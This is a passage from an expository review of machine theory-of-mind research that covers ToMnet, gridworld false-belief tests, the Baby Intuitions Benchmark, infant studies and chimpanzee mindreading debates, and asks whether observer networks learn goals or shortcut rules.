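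0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 0.5

ToMnet's predictions followed the expected pattern. When an agent had walked a long way to the orange object, ToMnet predicted that it would go to orange from any starting point, but when the agent had walked only a short way to the green object, ToMnet mostly predicted that it would go to whatever object was near.

Rabinowitz and colleagues point out that children reason jointly about costs and rewards in a similar way. But these agents came in only two kinds, so an observer could handle them with a switch between "goes to its preferred colour" and "goes to a nearby object". The experiments included no agents between these two kinds, such as one penalised 0.1 per step, which would accept a detour of up to ten steps for a favourite object worth about 1. An observer with a variable for the step penalty might place such an agent between the two kinds, while one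 with a switch would have to treat it as one or the other.

### Trained agents and the information bottleneck

The planners all decide in the same way, so to get more varied behaviour, Rabinowitz and colleagues trained neural networks to act by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). These agents received a reward of 1 for reaching a star and another 1 for taking a favourite object afterwards. Taking any other object earned nothing and ended the episode. "Blind" agents received only their own last action and reward as input. The others saw a 5 × 5 window around themselves, and some of these had a memory while the rest reacted only to what was in view.

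ToMnet was trained on 120 agents and tested on 120 new ones. The researchers built each set from only 30 separately trained networks, making four agents from each network by permuting its object inputs. The agents were therefore less varied than 120 separately trained networks would be, since a pink-seeker and a blue-seeker could be the same network with the colours relabelled. This makes an agent's preference unusually easy to separate from everything else about it.

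The table gives the average loss on the new agents, where lower is better. Guessing evenly among the five actions would give an action loss of log 5, or 1.61.

| Version of ToMnet | Next action | Object taken | Successor representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither character net nor mental state net | 1.12 | 0.36 | 2.53 |
| Character net only | 0.86 | 0.16 | 2.21 |
| Mental state net only | 0.98 | 0.30 | 2.29 |
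| Both | 0.73 | 0.14 | 2.04 |
| Both, character embeddings shuffled among agents | 1.69 | 0.78 | 3.19 |
| Both, mental state embeddings shuffled among agents | 1.20 | 0.23 | 2.33 |

Almost all the information about which object an agent will take comes from its past episodes. In the shuffled rows, the prediction net receives another agent's embedding, which is a crude intervention. ToMnet then predicts actions worse than if it gave every action equal probability, so it uses the information in the embedding. But the shuffle changes the agent's species as well as its favourite object, so the result doesn't show that changing the favourite alone would turn the predicted path towards a different object.

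What the embedding held was hard to see at first. ToMnet trained poorly on these agents with two numbers, and with eight the researchers could find no structure. They then added an *information bottleneck*. Instead of a fixed value, each of the eight dimensions became a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, from which the prediction net received a random draw. Training added a penalty for every dimension:

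β × ½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

A dimension with μ = 0 and σ = 1 carries no information about the agent and adds no penalty to the loss. One with μ = 1 and σ = 0.1 adds a penalty of 2.31β, or 0.023 at the final setting of β = 0.01, so it reduces the total loss only if it lowers the prediction loss by more than that.

Under this pressure, four of the eight dimensions stopped carrying information. Two of the others separated the three species, and the remaining two separated agents by favourite object. For blind agents, the object dimensions carried no information either. A blind agent is rewarded for a particular object, as other agents are, but it can't find that object on purpose, so its behaviour doesn't show which one it is. The embedding therefore records a goal only to the extent that the goal affects behaviour, as one would expect of a summary learned for prediction.

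With the bottleneck, the researchers also discovered that their agents with sight but no memory had learned to follow walls, by either the right-hand rule or the left-hand rule. These agents formed two clusters, and when the researchers fed the centre of each cluster to the prediction net, the predicted routes ran anticlockwise for one and clockwise for the other. This intervention is cleaner than the shuffle, but it isolates a behavioural regularity, which ToMnet stores in the same way as a favourite object, as a position in the embedding. The bottleneck shows that a network can predict these agents with a code that separates species from preference, but it does not prove that the earlier network, with its eight unrestricted numbers, kept them apart.

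Mahdavian and Diehl Martinez (2018), in *Theory of Machine Networks*, applied a simplified version of ToMnet's architecture to cars. In a racing simulator, they recorded 60,000 pairs of control inputs and resulting movements from 54 cars on the Nürburgring track. The network trained on 42 of the cars and predicted the other 12 almost as well, with a mean squared error of 0.008 against 0.004. Its embeddings grouped the sport utility vehicles tightly, and the track cars too, probably because of their extreme weights, while ordinary sports cars were scattered. Mahdavian and Diehl Martinez meant this as a step towards modelling minds, not as an objection to ToMnet, but it also works as a control experiment. A car's weight is a hidden property that explains its movements, just as a favourite object explains an agent's, and the method can recover either. Clusters in an embedding therefore show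 that the network has found a useful hidden property, which may or may not be a goal.

### The gridworld false-belief test

Rabinowitz and colleagues gave agents false beliefs by swapping the positions of objects. Whenever an agent stepped on the star, there was a 0.1 probability that the four other objects would instantly change places. An agent with a 5 × 5 view could see only two cells in each direction, so it did not notice changes farther away. ToMnet trained on 40 such agents, then predicted the behaviour of another 40 from four past episodes of each.

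For their version of the Sally-Anne test, the researchers steered an agent past its favourite blue object and on to the star, and then either swapped the objects or left them alone. They measured how far the swap reduced the agent's probability of turning back:

(π(back | no swap) − π(back | swap)) / π(back | no swap)

The probability of turning back fell sharply when the star was close enough for the agent to see the swap, and didn't change when the star was farther away. ToMnet's predictions followed the same pattern, even though ToMnet saw every swap. The researchers then repeated the comparison in ordinary mazes, using a general measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The pattern held, except that ToMnet predicted some effect from swaps well outside the agents' view, though these swaps didn't affect the agents' behavior.

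Both versions of the test compare the observer's predictions with and without a swap. The observer passes if a distant swap doesn't change its prediction, but it would also pass if it ignored distant cells. When agents all have the same field of view, whether they can see a cell depends on its distance. The test therefore can't show whether the observer has learned that the agent didn't see the change, or only that things more than two cells away don't affect the agent's next step. The lack of a sharp cutoff at the edge of that view looks more like a learned association with distance than a rule about a 5 × 5 window.

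A fixed distance rule doesn't explain all the results, however. Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained ToMnet on a mixed population, with views from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, and ToMnet had to infer each agent's view from its past behaviour. It correctly predicted that agents with wide views would react to more distant swaps. It also predicted that an unseen swap would change an agent's path later on, when the agent discovers its mistake and starts to search. An observer that ignored distant cells would predict no change at any point. A more flexible rule could still explain these results: "this agent reacts to things within r cells of wherever it is", applied at each step along the route. That rule requires information about how far the agent can see, but not about what it believes.

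The researchers were most surprised that ToMnet passed the test in ordinary mazes even when its training contained no swaps. This is real generalisation, because the training included no examples of an agent acting on a mistake. But agents in those training episodes ignored objects they had not yet come near. A network could learn from this alone that distant objects seldom affect an agent's next step, and that would be enough to pass much of the test.

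### Predicting what agents report

An agent's next move does not always show what it has noticed. Some agents with wide views saw their favourite object appear beside them but mostly waited one step before turning towards it. Rabinowitz and colleagues speculate that these agents can safely wait, whereas an agent with a 3 × 3 view may lose sight of the object after a single move.

The researchers therefore trained the agents to report their beliefs as well. At every step, an agent gave the probability that each object was in each of the grid's 121 cells, or absent. ToMnet was given a new output to predict these reports and was trained with them as labels, but its input was still only the agents' movements. It learned that a swap changes an agent's report only if the agent can see it, and that agents with a 9 × 9 view respond to more distant swaps, though its predictions again changed gradually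 at the edge of the view. With the bottleneck in place, its character embedding separated agents by field of view and by favourite object, but barely distinguished 7 × 7 from 9 × 9 views, which lead to nearly the same behaviour.

An agent computes its belief report and its next move from the same memory, but the report doesn't affect the move, so by predicting reports, ToMnet predicts one more output of the agent. ToMnet's own belief and action predictions also branch off from shared layers, and overwriting the predicted belief would not change the predicted action. The predicted belief therefore fails the test for a belief variable. The shared layers may contain such a variable, but the experiment doesn't locate it.

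Rabinowitz and colleagues see two obstacles to using this method outside the laboratory. It needs labels for other agents' beliefs, which people rarely get, and it would have to predict a belief about every aspect of the world.

### Can theory of mind arise from watching?

Rabinowitz and colleagues concluded that "representational Theory of Mind can arise simply by observing competent agents", and they gave no special credit to ToMnet's architecture. "Representational" here means that the observer treats an agent as acting on its own picture of the world rather than on the world itself. This is a fair description of ToMnet's predictions, but the experiments don't establish that the network represents agents this way internally. A record of what the agent has seen during the episode would have to pass through the mental state embedding, which the researchers examined only by removing or shuffling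 it. The embedding holds 32 numbers for each cell, so a probe could look for the place where the agent last saw blue, and an intervention could change the location encoded there.

One could also test the claim from behaviour by keeping the present grid fixed and varying only what the agent saw on its way there. ToMnet's prediction should change if the network tracks beliefs, but stay the same if it only discounts distant objects.

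The test used agents that ToMnet had not seen before, but they differed from the agents it had learned from only in the random seed. Their architectures, tasks and training were the same, and all the mazes came from one generator. The researchers also selected the "competent" agents by training 33 networks for each design and keeping the best 20. The results therefore give little evidence of how ToMnet would predict an agent with a new kind of goal or a new way of making mistakes.

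ToMnet also saw the whole grid at all times. This makes the false-belief test harder in one respect, because the network has to keep its own information separate from the agent's, but it also means the network never has to remember or guess the layout. *Memory-Augmented Theory of Mind Network* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) removed this advantage by using an observer that sees only the room the agent is in. The agent starts in a room with coloured keys, passes through a room of distractions and finds a box whose colour tells it which key to fetch. While it is away, the keys may change places unseen. When the agent returns, the observer sees where the keys are now, but to predict the agent's path it needs to recall where they were before and what colour the box was.

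An observer that only gives less weight to what is far away would fail this test, because the right prediction depends on the old positions. ToMnet, which compresses past moments into a single vector, did worse than the new network, which stores them separately and looks up the relevant ones. In the examples shown, the new network drew mainly on the first visit to the key room and the moment when the agent found the box. A belief variable would need this information, but it would also be enough to apply the rule "it goes to where the matching key was on its last visit", which refers only to events the observer has seen.

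### Later networks

In Trait-ToM, this group's other network from the 2022 comparison, the agent's character embedding generates the weights of the prediction net, whereas in ToMnet it is one input among several. Each agent in effect gets its own predictor. With mixed training, this raised accuracy for agents that search systematically from 76 to 82 per cent on intentions and from 59.6 to 60.5 per cent on actions. The advantage was mostly in predicting turns. Both networks predicted forward steps well, which an observer can do by extending the current path, while a turn depends more on the kind of agent. Nguyen and colleagues supplied training labels for the agents' preferences and intentions but not for their search strategies or fields of view, yet the generated weights also clustered by strategy and field of view.

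A 2025 paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* argues that the gains of ToMnet and related models may come from memorised training patterns. Its variant, ToMnet-N, omits the mental state net to reduce such shortcuts. In the original ToMnet experiments, however, removing that net worsened action prediction, raising the loss from 0.73 to 0.86.

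Another response is to design the network's layers around psychological concepts. In *HiVAE*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) arranged a network in three levels named belief, desire and intention, and had it predict the destinations of simulated walkers on a campus map with 3,185 locations. After a quarter of the walk, its error was 0.10, compared with 0.86 for ToMnet, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2 (the worst possible). Removing levels made its predictions worse. However, the researchers say the three levels have no established link to actual beliefs, desires or intentions, because training rewarded only prediction and reconstruction. The network's error was also almost the same near the end of a walk as after the first quarter, which is odd for a network that infers a destination from a path.

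The same group's structured network trains on true preferences and beliefs as labels. Doering and colleagues found that removing the belief part changed accuracy by less than one percentage point, while removing the preference part lowered it sharply. The belief estimates were weak, scoring 33 per cent on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, for places that a walker wrongly believed closed. The structure helped more when the walkers held combinations of false beliefs that were absent from training. In those tests, the network predicted the right destination in 52 per cent of complete walks, against 44 per cent for a comparison network that had the same labels but could bypass the estimates.

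In *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks*, Wang and Wang (2025) used text instead of grids. They trained a language model from scratch on Sally-Anne stories with questions such as "where does Oliver think the ball is?" They then tested it on second-order questions, such as where Oliver thinks Jack thinks the ball is, and third-order questions, without training it on either. The stories had four to six characters and three or four containers. The model answered first-order questions almost perfectly and second-order questions with 56 to 79 per cent accuracy. Wang and Wang compare this with the 25 or 33 per cent expected from picking a container at random, and conclude that the model generalises spontaneously to higher orders.

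Random picking is too low a bar, because of how they define the right answer. If Oliver was present when Jack left, the answer is Jack's belief. If not, it is Oliver's own. A model can therefore ignore Jack and answer every question with Oliver's belief, which it has learned to do perfectly. With n characters, m pairs in which one saw the other leave, and q containers, this shortcut is right with probability

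1 − m / (n(n − 1)) × (1 − 1/q)

With four characters, four such pairs and three containers, the shortcut scores 1 − (1/3)(2/3) = 78 per cent, and the model scored 79 per cent. With six characters, nine pairs and three containers, the shortcut scores 80 per cent, and the model scored 56 per cent. Across the twelve kinds of story, the shortcut scores between 70 and 84 per cent, and the model beat it only in the two simplest, by one or two points. Larger versions of the model, with about a billion parameters, levelled off above 80 per cent. If that figure holds for every kind of story, they beat the shortcut in most of them and must have learned something beyond it.

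## Tests that separate goals from habits in observer networks and infants

ToMnet's test mazes came from the same generator as its training mazes, so its results show little about what an observer network predicts when an agent's goal and habit would lead to different actions. Developmental psychologists had been designing such situations for years, because infants can't say what they expect.

### Looking times and a reaching hand

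Infant studies usually use a method called *violation of expectation*. An experimenter shows an infant similar events several times, then shows two endings and measures how long the infant looks at each. Infants tend to look longer at events that surprise them. One ending looks much like the earlier events but makes no sense to someone who has understood them, and the other looks newer but makes sense. An infant who reacts only to changes in appearance should look longer at the sensible ending.

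In Woodward's 1998 study, infants aged 5 and 9 months watched a hand repeatedly reach for a ball on the left instead of a bear on the right. After the toys switched places, the infants looked longer when the hand reached left for the bear than when it reached right for the ball, even though the left was the familiar direction. They seem to have expected the hand to go for the ball, wherever it was.

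Woodward also tested infants with a mechanical claw. According to *An Infant-Cognition Inspired Machine Benchmark for Identifying Agency, Affiliation, Belief, and Intention* (Li, Yasuda and colleagues, 2024), 5-month-olds expected the hand to keep reaching for the same toy but had no such expectation of the claw. If infants simply associated whatever moved with the toy it touched, they should have formed the same expectation about the claw. The control doesn't show that infants attribute a desire to the person, since they might just expect hands to return to the same object.

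### The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

BIB turns this and several other infant experiments into short videos of coloured shapes moving on a grid, seen from above. Each episode has eight familiarisation videos and then a test video with either an expected or an unexpected ending. In the preference task, the agent goes eight times to the same one of two objects, which is always in roughly the same place. The objects then swap places. In the expected ending, the agent takes a new path to its usual object, and in the unexpected ending, it takes its usual path to the other one.

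The remaining tasks test whether an observer

- ties a preference to one agent and not to a newcomer,
- allows for walls that make the preferred object unreachable,
- predicts short paths for agents that have moved efficiently, but not for agents that have wandered,
- treats fetching a key as a means of opening a barrier, which the agent will skip when no barrier is in the way.

Prediction error is the network's counterpart to an infant's looking time. Gandhi and colleagues found the largest single-frame error in each test video and counted the network as correct if that error was larger for the unexpected ending. Chance performance is 50 per cent.

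The networks first trained on 28,000 simpler episodes, all with expected endings. In some, an agent crossed the grid to a single object. In others, two objects lay right beside the agent and it always took the same one. No training episode showed an agent crossing the grid to one of two objects, so a network has to combine what it learned from both kinds of episode to pass the preference task.

### Low error and the wrong expectation

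Gandhi and colleagues tested three networks modelled on ToMnet, each of which condensed the familiarisation videos into a character embedding. The first, a feedforward network, encoded each moment separately, averaged the results and predicted the agent's next action. The second, a recurrent network, also predicted the next action but read the moments in order. The third, also recurrent, predicted the next frame of the video. The networks scored 26.3, 48.3 and 47.6 per cent respectively on the preference task.

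The feedforward network's score of 26.3 per cent is the most informative of the three because it is so far below chance. In almost three quarters of the pairs, the network made its larger error when the agent went to its usual object in a new place. Over many episodes, a network that had learned the location would produce such a lopsided result, whereas one that guessed would not. This network resembles the observer in the pink and green example that predicts "it goes left". If it had followed that rule in every pair, it would have scored zero. It would be expected to score 26.3 per cent if it followed the rule in 47.4 per cent of pairs and guessed in the other 52.6 per cent, getting half of those right (0.526 × 0.5 = 0.263).

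The two recurrent networks scored about as well as guessing would, but their predictions followed a pattern. In about 70 per cent of trials, they predicted that the agent would go to the nearer object. Always choosing the nearer object would score 50 per cent if the preferred object is the nearer one half the time. Nothing in training discouraged this rule, because no agent ever walked past a near object to reach a far one. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that video length also contributed. The two-object training videos were short because the objects were so close to the agent, and a recurrent network may not cope with the longer test videos.

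Training error did little to predict these results. *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) reports an error of about 0.03 for the action predictors on held-out training episodes, or 0.8 per cent of the maximum, with one exception. On the two-object training task, the recurrent action predictor's error was about ten times that of the feedforward network. The recurrent network's failure on the preference task may therefore have begun in training, whereas the feedforward network had learned the training task well and still based its predictions on location.

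All three networks scored between 92.8 and 99.9 per cent on the two versions of the efficient-movement test, which is based on a 1995 study of 12-month-olds by György Gergely and colleagues. In this test, an agent goes round a wall to reach an object. When the wall disappears or moves, the agent either takes the new shortest path or repeats its old detour. The high scores show that the networks had not just memorised routes. But each episode has only one object, so the observer never has to work out which object the agent wants. The networks had learned something like a path-finding procedure without a goal variable to supply the destination.

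The networks also applied the procedure too widely. An observer should no longer predict short paths for agents that wandered during familiarisation, but the video network scored 50.1 per cent on telling these agents from efficient ones. In the tests with keys and barriers, the networks scored almost 99 per cent or more when there was no barrier and predicting that the agent would go straight to the object was enough. When a barrier blocked the object, that prediction was wrong, and they scored between 47 and 63 per cent.

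### Infants on the same tasks

Stojnić and colleagues showed BIB videos to 11-month-olds over Zoom. Their first experiment, with 26 infants, covered only the preference and efficient-movement tasks, and the infants looked longer at the unexpected ending in both. The preregistered second experiment included 58 infants and covered all six tasks, with 47 to 49 infants on each. Infants again looked longer at the unexpected ending in those two tasks, though the preference result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049, after 0.040 in the first experiment). The efficient-movement result was clearer (p = 0.008).

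The infants failed the other four tasks. They looked about equally long whether or not the agent's usual object was reachable (p = 0.89), and whether or not the agent fetched a key it didn't need (p = 0.85). When a new agent appeared, they tended to look longer at the ending meant to be expected (p = 0.07). For agents that had wandered, looking times didn't differ significantly between efficient and inefficient paths (p = 0.12).

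Stojnić and colleagues offer reasons for these failures. The new agent may have attracted attention just because it was new, and infants had no experience of how the key worked. Where the walls changed between familiarisation and test, infants may have thought the new layout was a different place and not expected the agent to have the same goal there. Earlier studies, most of which gave infants richer cues such as live actors, found that infants do tie goals to individual agents and understand tools they already know or have handled.

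These explanations are plausible, but the study didn't test them. The same is true of the suggestion that the recurrent networks failed because the videos were long. Unfamiliar displays could hide an ability in networks as well as in infants. The infants' failures also limit what we can conclude from their success on the preference task, where the objects moved but the walls stayed the same. A goal variable has to be usable in new layouts, and the infants gave no sign of using one in the tasks where the walls changed and the agent had a preference. They did adjust to new walls in the efficient-movement task, but there they, like the networks, had only one object to consider.

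Stojnić and colleagues compared infants with networks by putting looking times and prediction errors on a common scale and measuring the distance between them across the six tasks. The distance from the infants was 0.297 for the video network, 0.319 for the recurrent action predictor and 0.492 for the feedforward one. A baseline that gave every ending a surprise score of zero was closer to the infants than any of the networks, at 0.143.

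This is a poor fit, but the distance measures resemblance to infants, not correctness. The baseline's distance of 0.143 is, by definition, the typical size of the infants' response, which was small because they were indifferent on most tasks. An observer that confidently solved all six tasks would also have been far from the infants' responses.

Stojnić and colleagues also say that infants, unlike the networks, expect efficiency even of agents that used to wander. The evidence is weak. It rests on the lack of a significant difference between infants' responses to the two kinds of agent, and the effect was not significant for the wandering agents alone.

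### A planner with goals built in

Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022), in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, used inverse planning instead of a trained network. In their program, each agent has lasting preferences among objects and a lasting level of efficiency, β, and picks a goal in each video according to its preferences. The program searches for the route to each possible goal that takes the least effort and, as in the Boltzmann-rational model, gives moves that take less effort a higher probability. It then uses Bayes' rule to calculate probabilities for the goal and β from the observed moves.

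The program starts by giving each object an equal probability of being the agent's goal. If there are two objects and the agent goes to pink in all eight familiarisation videos, the probability that it will go to pink next is (8 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 0.9. If the agent goes to pink again, this probability shifts by only 0.1, from 0.9 to 1. If it goes to green, the shift is 0.9. The program treats shifts above about 0.5 as implausible, and also checks for sudden changes in efficiency and unexplained moves.

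Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' program scored 99.7 per cent on preference, 99.2 on telling agents apart and at least 94.9 on every other test. It has a goal variable that stays the same across routes and determines its predictions, and its route search can apply that goal to any new layout. But the researchers supplied that variable. They also supplied the rules of the grid, including what keys do, and a step that removes unreachable objects from the list of possible goals. The program read the positions and identities of the shapes from data files instead of from video. The networks never saw implausible endings in training, but the program's cut-offs came from 220 synthetic episodes that included them. The program had to learn only two things from the familiarisation videos, which object each agent preferred and how efficiently the agent moved.

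Its success therefore shows that eight videos contain enough information to solve BIB and that an explicit goal variable is a good way to use that information, but not that a network would develop such a variable by learning to predict.

*AGENT*, a benchmark that Tianmin Shu and colleagues published in 2021, had already given a similar result. It uses 3D animations with obstacles that include ramps and bridges, and Shu and colleagues checked its expected answers against adults' judgements. A planner with built-in physics did well on it, but Li and colleagues caution that such planners succeed on synthetic tests built on assumptions like the planners' own, and may do worse in real situations. Networks trained to predict actions did better on *AGENT* than on BIB. Gandhi and colleagues attribute this to a smaller difference between training and test in *AGENT*.

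### Networks that learn more

The strongest evidence from BIB that a network can learn to track an object comes from a video transformer, a network that compares parts of different frames directly. In *Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants*, Hein and Diepold (2023) trained it on BIB's ordinary training videos to predict the next frame and the agent's next position. The network received only video frames as input, but the position labels used in training identified which shape was the agent. On preference, it scored 80.8 per cent by the worst-frame measure and 82.1 per cent by average error.

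They then removed small patches of the familiarisation video to see which ones mattered. In 52.6 per cent of cases, the most important patch came from the last two frames, when the agent reaches its object. One familiarisation video worked almost as well as eight. The network may therefore be following the rule "the agent goes to whatever it reached last time". That rule is better than relying on a learned location because it still works when the objects move, but it does not depend on how consistently an agent chooses.

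The network also did not tie the choice to a particular agent. It scored at chance when a new agent appeared, and in 27.9 per cent of cases its predicted frames showed the old agent instead of the new one. In training, the key had always been next to the agent. On the key tasks it was usually far away, but 47 per cent of the network's predictions still put at least part of the agent's first step at the key.

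In *Neural Reasoning about Agents' Goals, Preferences, and Actions*, Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling (2024) got almost the opposite pattern from their network, IRENE. It represents each scene as a graph whose nodes are the shapes and whose links are spatial relations, such as "adjacent", and uses a transformer to summarise the familiarisation videos. The researchers supplied the type, colour, shape and position of everything on the grid, but no goals or preferences, so any goal variable in IRENE would be learned.

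The table gives each system's score in per cent, where 50 is chance.

| System | Preference | New agent | Unreachable object | Efficient path | Wandering agent | Blocking barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward action predictor, Gandhi and colleagues | 26.3 | 48.7 | 76.9 | 94.0 | 73.8 | 47.1 |
| Recurrent action predictor, Gandhi and colleagues | 48.3 | 48.2 | 81.6 | 92.8 | 56.5 | 56.8 |
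| Recurrent video predictor, Gandhi and colleagues | 47.6 | 50.3 | 74.0 | 99.2 | 50.1 | 62.9 |
| Video transformer, Hein and Diepold | 80.8 | 49.2 | 85.5 | 97.5 | 34.1 | 64.2 |
| IRENE, Bortoletto and colleagues | 48.5 | 74.9 | 85.8 | 98.1 | 85.7 | 83.5 |
| Frame-predicting transformer, Li and colleagues | 73.7 | 50.2 | 78.9 | 96.0 | 80.4 | 21.4 |
| Inverse planner, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues | 99.7 | 99.2 | 99.7 | 94.9 | 96.6 | 99.7 |

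Bortoletto and colleagues conclude that IRENE ties preferences to specific agents, but it performed at chance on the preference task, so it is unclear which preferences it could be tying to them. In the new-agent task, both endings show an agent taking the object that the familiar agent had avoided, and a network is correct if it makes the larger error when the familiar agent takes it. A network that made larger errors for familiar agents in general could be correct without any information about which object the agent liked.

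One of the researchers' own comparisons supports this suspicion. When they kept only the links between adjacent shapes, the network's score rose to 98.2 per cent on the new-agent task, but it scored only 49.8 per cent on preference and 31.7 per cent on efficient paths. A network that can't predict efficient paths is unlikely to have passed the new-agent task by working out where each agent wants to go.

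IRENE's defenders could reply that the objects move during familiarisation in the new-agent task, which makes a preference for an object easier to distinguish from a preference for a location than in the preference task. Comparing the familiar agent's trips to its preferred object with its trips to the other one in those episodes would show whether this is right.

IRENE's gains on barriers are more convincing, because the simple rule of going straight to the object fails there. But IRENE did worse than the older networks where that rule works, scoring 78.4 per cent with no barrier and 52.4 per cent with an irrelevant barrier. Leaving the key-and-barrier episodes out of its training raised its average on the key tasks from 71.5 to 80.4 per cent, because a network that ignores barriers is right in two of the three versions.

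### From goals to beliefs

Li and colleagues built a successor to BIB with eight new tasks and trained a transformer to predict the next frame. The transformer had scored 73.7 per cent on BIB's preference task, but it scored 40.8 per cent on a new task that repeats Woodward's swap in a slightly different setting. So what it had learned about preferences on BIB did not carry over to a close variant of the same test. When the shape moved by itself, the transformer leaned towards location, with a smaller prediction error for the old location in 59 per cent of pairs. In the control condition, the counterpart to the mechanical claw, a spinner pushes the shape, so an observer should have no reason to expect the shape to seek out an object. The transformer's error was smaller for the old location in 53.5 per cent of those pairs.

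Two more tasks concern belief. An agent looks for an object in one of two rooms, and a second agent moves the object to the other room. If the first agent saw the move, it should go to the new room, and the network scored 97.5 per cent. If it did not see the move, it should go to the old room, and the network scored 2.4 per cent. In this second case, the network almost always predicted that the agent would go to the object's actual location, like the observer that tracks the pink object but not the agent's belief about it. Trouble with rooms or paths can't explain this failure, because the network did so well when the agent saw the move. Li and colleagues note that the network might not have learned that the grey screens block an agent's view.

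*Standoff*, by Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues, uses a contest based on a chimpanzee experiment to test whether a network can account for an opponent's beliefs. A large and a small treat go into two of five boxes and may then be moved, sometimes while a wall blocks the opponent's view. The opponent goes for the large treat if it thinks it knows where that treat is, and it wins if both players choose the same box. To choose its own box well, the network therefore has to predict the opponent's choice. It should take the small treat if the opponent knows where the large one is, but the large one may be free if the opponent is mistaken.

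The opponent can have a true belief, a false belief or no belief about each of the two treats, which gives nine conditions. A recurrent network scored at least 97 per cent on the conditions it was trained on. Michelson and colleagues then trained it on trials with no opponent and trials in which the opponent knew where both treats were. It did poorly with ignorant or mistaken opponents wherever the best choice was different. The researchers conclude that the network tends to learn shallow patterns.

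That conclusion is fair for this network, but its training did not favor learning anything else. The rule "take the small treat if there is an opponent" was correct every time. Tracking beliefs would have fitted the data equally well, but the training included no examples of how an ignorant opponent behaves. Chimpanzees and children, by contrast, take such tests after years of experience with others who fail to see things.

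In a follow-up paper, *Leveraging first-person experience to infer third-person beliefs in a competitive gridworld task*, Michelson, Sanyal and Kunda divided the problem into modules. One set computes what the player sees, believes and should choose, and a parallel set does the same for the opponent. With hand-written rules in every module, the program performed perfectly in all conditions. The researchers then replaced modules with small networks trained only on whether the final choice was right.

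The module for the opponent's beliefs generalised well from simple cases of ignorance to harder cases that included false beliefs, but the module for when the opponent could see did not. That module only had to detect whether a wall was in the way at each of five moments, yet after training on simpler cases the program chose correctly in just 40 to 52 per cent of the harder ones. Making the player's and opponent's modules share the same weights, on the theory that we understand others by simulating them, brought no consistent improvement. Hand-written rules supplied the successful belief module with information about what the opponent saw, so the experiment shows that a network can learn to update a belief variable when the variable is already built in and the inputs are correct.

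*BabyReasoningBench* (2026) adapts developmental experiments, including false-belief tests, for small language models trained on the kind of input a child might receive. Recent benchmarks that adapt infant tests for video models mostly concern physics, but they raise a problem that also applies to BIB.

### What a score can establish

All these video tests treat prediction error as a measure of surprise. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) states the underlying assumption that a model whose predictions capture the right principles should make smaller errors on plausible videos than on implausible ones. The tests rely on the converse, that smaller errors on plausible videos show the model has captured those principles, but errors can differ for other reasons. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) objects that most evaluations pool errors over large areas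 or long stretches of video, so a high score may come from something unrelated to the violation. Its remedy is to measure error only where and when the violation is visible. The pooling method can also change scores on BIB. With the same predictions, Hein and Diepold's transformer scored 84.7 per cent on the key tasks when judged by the frame with the largest error and 92.6 per cent when judged by average error.

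Even a sound score excludes only the rules that the test was designed to detect. Swapping the objects shows whether the observer has learned a location, and putting the preferred object farther away shows whether it relies on distance. Neither change detects an observer that predicts the agent will go to whatever it reached last time.

One could test for that rule by adding walls to the familiarisation videos. Suppose that in five of the eight videos, including the last, a wall blocks access to the pink object and the agent takes green. In the other three, both objects are within reach and the agent takes pink. At test, both are within reach. An observer that copies the agent's last or most frequent choice will predict green. An inverse planner learns nothing about preferences from the five forced choices, so it gives pink a probability of (3 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.8. A network that also predicted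 pink would have done more than count the agent's choices or copy the last one. It might still be using a longer rule, such as "the agent goes to the object it took when both were within reach". Sceptics about theory of mind in chimpanzees have long made similar objections.

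## The same dispute about animals and infants

Researchers who study animals faced this problem well before anyone trained an observer network. In *Chimpanzee minds*, Povinelli and Vonk argue that no experiment of the usual kind, however well controlled, could show that chimpanzees think about mental states. Philosophers call this the *logical problem*. In this debate, "mindreading" means theory of mind, and "behaviour reading" means predicting others' actions from behavioural regularities alone.

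### A competition for food

Both sides often discuss an experiment that Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello published in 2001. Heyes (2014) describes the procedure in *Animal mindreading*. A subordinate and a dominant chimpanzee waited behind doors on opposite sides of an enclosure with two barriers. While the subordinate watched, a person hid food on the subordinate's side of one barrier. The dominant's door was open during the hiding in some trials and closed in others. Both animals then entered, the subordinate with a head start. Subordinates were more likely to get the food if the dominant's door had been closed.

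Hare and colleagues took this as evidence that chimpanzees understand something about seeing and knowing. The sceptics' argument against them runs as follows, in steps close to those that Halina sets out in *There Is No Special Problem of Mindreading in Nonhuman Animals* (2015):

1. The subordinate can't observe what the dominant knows. It has to infer this from a cue, such as the dominant facing the food during the hiding (cue → knowledge).
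2. The inference helps only if the subordinate also expects a dominant that knows where the food is to go there (knowledge → action).
3. An animal with both links has everything it needs to link the cue directly to the action (cue → action).
4. An animal with only the direct link would make the same choices in every condition.
5. The choices are therefore no evidence that the subordinate thinks about knowledge.

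A subordinate animal could have learned the direct link from years of watching dominants. Training scores can't show whether an observer network represents goals either, because any computation that gives the right probabilities scores equally well.

Hare and colleagues also ran a control in which one dominant chimpanzee watched the food being hidden and a different one came in to compete for it. Subordinates did better against the newcomer. Povinelli and Vonk reply that a chimpanzee could have learned that only individuals who were present and facing the food go for it. They expect every further control to supply another cue from which a chimpanzee could learn such a rule.

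The experiment has also drawn more ordinary criticism. Heyes notes that Povinelli's laboratory had trouble reproducing such results, and that a dominant animal that knew where the food was may have moved faster and scared the subordinate off. According to *Vicarious representation*, researchers have since replicated the food-competition findings with sufficient controls. Better controls can rule out the explanation based on the dominant's speed, but they don't address the five steps.

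### Many experiments and one variable

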